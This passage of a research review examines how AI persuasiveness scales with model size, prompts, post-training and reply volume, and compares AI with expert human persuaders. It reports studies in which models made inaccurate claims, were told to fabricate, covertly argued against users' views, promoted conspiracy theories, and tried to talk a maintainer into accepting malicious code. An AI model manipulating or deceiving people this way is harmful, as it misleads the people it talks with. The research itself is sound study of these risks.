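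Personalization, the focus of much public concern, added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64). The models received the person's initial opinion and reasons. In the later experiments, they also received details such as age, education and party. Hackenburg and Margetts had found no benefit from tailoring single messages, but their experiment was too small to detect an effect of this size.

All of these comparisons come from conversations. The 2025 experiments did not test how much a reward model or a better prompt would raise the effect of a 200-word message.

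### Facts, and how many of them are true

Hackenburg and his co-authors think most of these gains come from information density, the number of fact-checkable claims the AI makes in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to count the claims, 466,769 in all. Prompts that produced more claims also tended to persuade better, and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The team estimates that differences in information density explain 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion between conditions, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

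The number of claims may help explain why the fact-based prompt succeeded, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the Llama models, the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. In the third experiment, a prompt to stress that other people agree with the position produced almost three times as many claims as the simple instruction (12.0 against 4.3) but persuaded slightly less. The content of the claims evidently matters too. The correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts is 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99 because there were only eight prompts. The team assigned the prompts at random, but each prompt changes more about a conversation than the number of claims in it.

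The gains in persuasion often came with a loss of accuracy. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which the team counts as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% under the fact-based prompt and 78% under other prompts. That version was about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its predecessor. Using the reward model made the Llama models 2.2 percentage points less accurate. Training them to imitate successful conversations made them 4.9 percentage points more accurate, though it had not made them more persuasive.

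Among the models with identical post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. This pattern did not hold among models post-trained by their developers. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same as for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The much older GPT-3.5 was more accurate than both.

The inaccurate claims look more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly than the reason people changed their minds. When the team told the 405-billion-parameter Llama model to make things up whenever that would help, it became no more persuasive, in contrast to Anthropic's earlier result. This was a weak test, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Comparing conditions across all three experiments gives somewhat better evidence. For a given total number of claims, conditions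 with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive.

Finally, the team estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, prompt, post-training and personalization. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasive effect, without using the outcomes of those conversations to make the predictions. The average effect was 15.9 points overall and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. The 2024 analysis had put the ceiling for single messages from general-purpose models at about 12 points. In the 500 selected conversations, the AI made an average of 22.5 checkable claims, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

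## The 2026 trials and the arguments about persuasion risk

The scaling results matter mainly because people infer from them that larger models will become superhuman persuaders, that the owners of those models will gain most of the influence, and that effects in experiments will carry over into politics. These arguments rest on different premises, and the log law affects only some of them.

### Superhuman persuasion

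The argument that language models will become superhuman persuaders as they grow assumes that persuasiveness increases with size and that developers will keep building larger models. The 2024 experiment weakens the first assumption, because making a model ten times larger adds only about 3 points to the effect of a single message, or less if the curve levels off. But models can become more persuasive than people by means other than size, and they are already more persuasive in text conversations.

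The main evidence comes from *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), revised in November as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, funded the work. The paper reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI without knowing which, and rated the position again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI was one of six frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by giving information. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

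| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament began with 1,154 laypeople and ran for four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. No individual persuader had an estimated effect above AI's average, although the estimates are rough because each debater had only about 20 conversations.

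Hackenburg and colleagues then invited the debaters back for coaching. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of them practised against the AI, read its instructions, and saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, they trailed by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it.

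The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. When the team shortened and slowed the AI's replies to about 55 words and 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6), and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

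Volume is therefore the leading explanation, although the constraint changed length, speed and content together. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested a milder cut in volume, in conversations meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. A model told to be as brief as possible wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about a third fewer claims, with no detectable loss of effect. The two results are compatible. If the difference between 37 and 12 claims accounts for 4.2 points, then on a logarithmic scale a cut of one third would account for about 1.5, too little for the conspiracy experiment to detect.

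The AI's victory over experts is also compatible with a flat scaling curve for single messages. In the 2024 experiment, every model was asked for about 200 words, so none could gain an advantage from volume, and the best models did about as well as the human writers. In the expert trial, the AI and the experts also did about equally well when the AI had to write at human length and speed. Without that limit, six or seven replies of 294 words add up to almost 2,000 words, and writing faster than a person does not require a larger model. Models can also be much more persuasive than people even if further increases in size add little. The trial compared a handful of frontier models rather than varying size, so how much size contributed to their lead is unknown.

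Chen and colleagues found that newer models outperformed campaign advertisements, but their comparison was similarly unbalanced. In their first experiment, a conversation with a model could last 500 seconds, while the competing human message on immigration was a video of 30 to 60 seconds.

Human persuaders might do better against AI under other rules. The platform in the expert trial disabled pasting and did not let them type while they waited, so they could not use prepared answers the way campaign staff can. All the conversations were in writing, and most people speak much faster than they type.

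In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed for donations with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6. The AI was about three times as effective, but this ratio is very uncertain because the interval for the canvassers' figure runs from 1.5 to 11.6. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain (11.3 to 18.1).

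Most of these effects wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the policies again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable. "Superhuman" fairly describes how AI compares with expert persuaders in text, but it is misleading if readers take it to mean that people can't resist.

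### Who would gain from persuasive AI

The fear that persuasive power will concentrate in whoever owns the largest models also rests on the assumption that size makes a model persuasive, and on the further assumption that only a few companies can afford that size. The opposite worry is that cheap small models will make persuasion available to everyone, including scammers and extremists. For single messages, the evidence favours this second worry. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were as persuasive as the human messages in 2024, and spending much more on a model adds only a few points of persuasion.

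The answer is less clear for conversations. With identical post-training, the largest Llama model was about 3.5 points more persuasive than the smallest. If two campaigns compete for the same voters, that lead could matter even though both use a competent model. The reward model that let the smallest model catch up depended on GPT-4o and tens of thousands of conversations with measured results.

Few people have transcripts paired with persuasion results. Hackenburg and colleagues published the numbers behind their expert trial but only 24 of the transcripts. AISI's policy is not to share the rest, partly because someone could use the paired data to train more persuasive models. A company with a popular chatbot could collect far more such data than any academic team, and outsiders would find it hard to tell how persuasive its private models had become. This practice has not been documented,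 but the possibility makes small public models weak evidence that nobody has a large private advantage.

Companies also decide what their models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this would give the companies influence even if every campaign had equal access to the models. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) found that such decisions can make a big difference. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, several frontier models substantially raised belief in a conspiracy theory when told to promote it, and substantially lowered belief when told to debunk it. Promotion became much less effective when the instructions required accurate information, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories.

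A model that refuses persuasion requests protects the public from customers who would make them, but the company can still train a version that complies. People who download an open model can also remove its safeguards. Competently persuasive models are therefore likely to become widely available, and any lasting advantage for the leading developers probably depends more on private data, post-training and control over what models will say than on parameter counts.

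### From experiments to political influence

An experiment measures the effect per exposure, which is how far the average person moves after reading a message or having a conversation. Political influence also depends on how many people the persuader reaches and how long the effect lasts. Roughly,

change in average opinion = share of people reached × effect per exposure × share of the effect that lasts.

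The log law describes only the effect per exposure. If that effect starts at the 2024 average of 5.8 points, making the model ten times larger would multiply it by about 1.5, while reaching ten times as many people would multiply the total effect by ten. Inferring political influence from the experimental effects therefore requires assuming that AI can get large numbers of people to pay attention.

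Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when it cannot simply demand attention. The field experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three conditions:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

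Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's attitudes vary). The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shift was 1 percentage point for stealth persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

If attitudes on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations is about 11 points, close to AI's effect in the expert trial. The field experiment therefore supports the earlier estimates of effect per exposure, but suggests that everyday chatbot use provides little effective exposure. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation.

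The stealth chatbot's estimated effect was small, perhaps because covert arguments are weak or because the policy rarely came up. A chatbot that raised the subject itself might have had more effect, or might have annoyed its users. The estimate is also imprecise. With about 1,000 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be zero or twice the estimate.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but that effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. The log law describes changes in attitudes, so it may not predict how model size affects behaviour.

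In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI persuasion has had no visible effect outside experiments. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of those it targeted. None of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on them scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

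The reply rate is the most informative of these figures. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 12.9 points, AI's average effect in the expert trial, the average among all targeted voters would have moved by only 0.2 points. The election results are much weaker evidence, because a half-point effect would be undetectable among everything else that moves votes and polls, and because generated advertisements differ from conversations.

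Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise considers attention harder to get than persuasiveness, and adds that existing views are difficult to change. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and co-authors that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving would be worthwhile for a campaign but would hardly give it a new kind of power. Some voters may also resent the approach. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine being contacted by a campaigner or a chatbot, and reports penalties both for trying to persuade and for using AI.

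The best reply is that reach could grow, and that some kinds of influence work with very little reach. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that can hold thousands of text conversations with voters in a day. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, decided to use them despite being "personally pretty against AI". According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), the bots also record what each voter wants, and campaigns use this to shape later messages.

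However, wider use of AI by campaigns does not always mean more persuasion. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC, 2026), the share of members who said AI played a significant or moderate role rose from 52% to 76% in a year. But they valued it mostly for internal work, such as drafting proposals and summarizing research. Only 20% listed writing emails, texts or fundraising appeals among its most valuable uses, down from 26%.

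Low reply rates matter less to someone who needs to persuade only a few people. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports of state-linked actors using AI to build false identities and get jobs at Western companies, and of extremist groups using it to expand recruitment. In one of AISI's own tests, a model tried to persuade an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code. AISI acknowledges that these examples don't show how effective AI influence is.

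AISI also cites a report that people running influence operations use AI to produce content quickly and in many languages. This lets them publish more but does not guarantee them an audience.

### Safety frameworks and size thresholds

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in opposite directions on persuasion. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks in December 2023. OpenAI dropped it in the April 2025 revision and said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the relevant threshold if its misuse could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes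 situations, causing severe harm.

Neither company defined this risk by parameters or training compute. Developers know both figures before they release a model, so such a threshold would be easy to apply, but it would miss much of the risk. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The 405-billion-parameter Llama model is above that threshold, but the small Llama model that became more persuasive than it with the help of a reward model took only about a fourteenth of the threshold to train. A compute threshold would also miss the differences of several points that come from post-training and from the length and speed of replies.

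Developers could instead test persuasiveness directly, in conversations with real people, using the best prompts and post-training available. They would need to repeat the test after major updates, since post-training can change the result without changing the model's size. The test would measure only the effect per exposure. The risk would also depend on whom the model could reach and what its operator wanted from them.

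Another option is to restrict models to human speed and message length, which Hackenburg describes in Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* as "a concrete mitigation labs and regulators can act on". But long, fast answers also make chatbots useful, so a company would first have to recognise which conversations were attempts at persuasion. Someone running an open model could ignore the limits.
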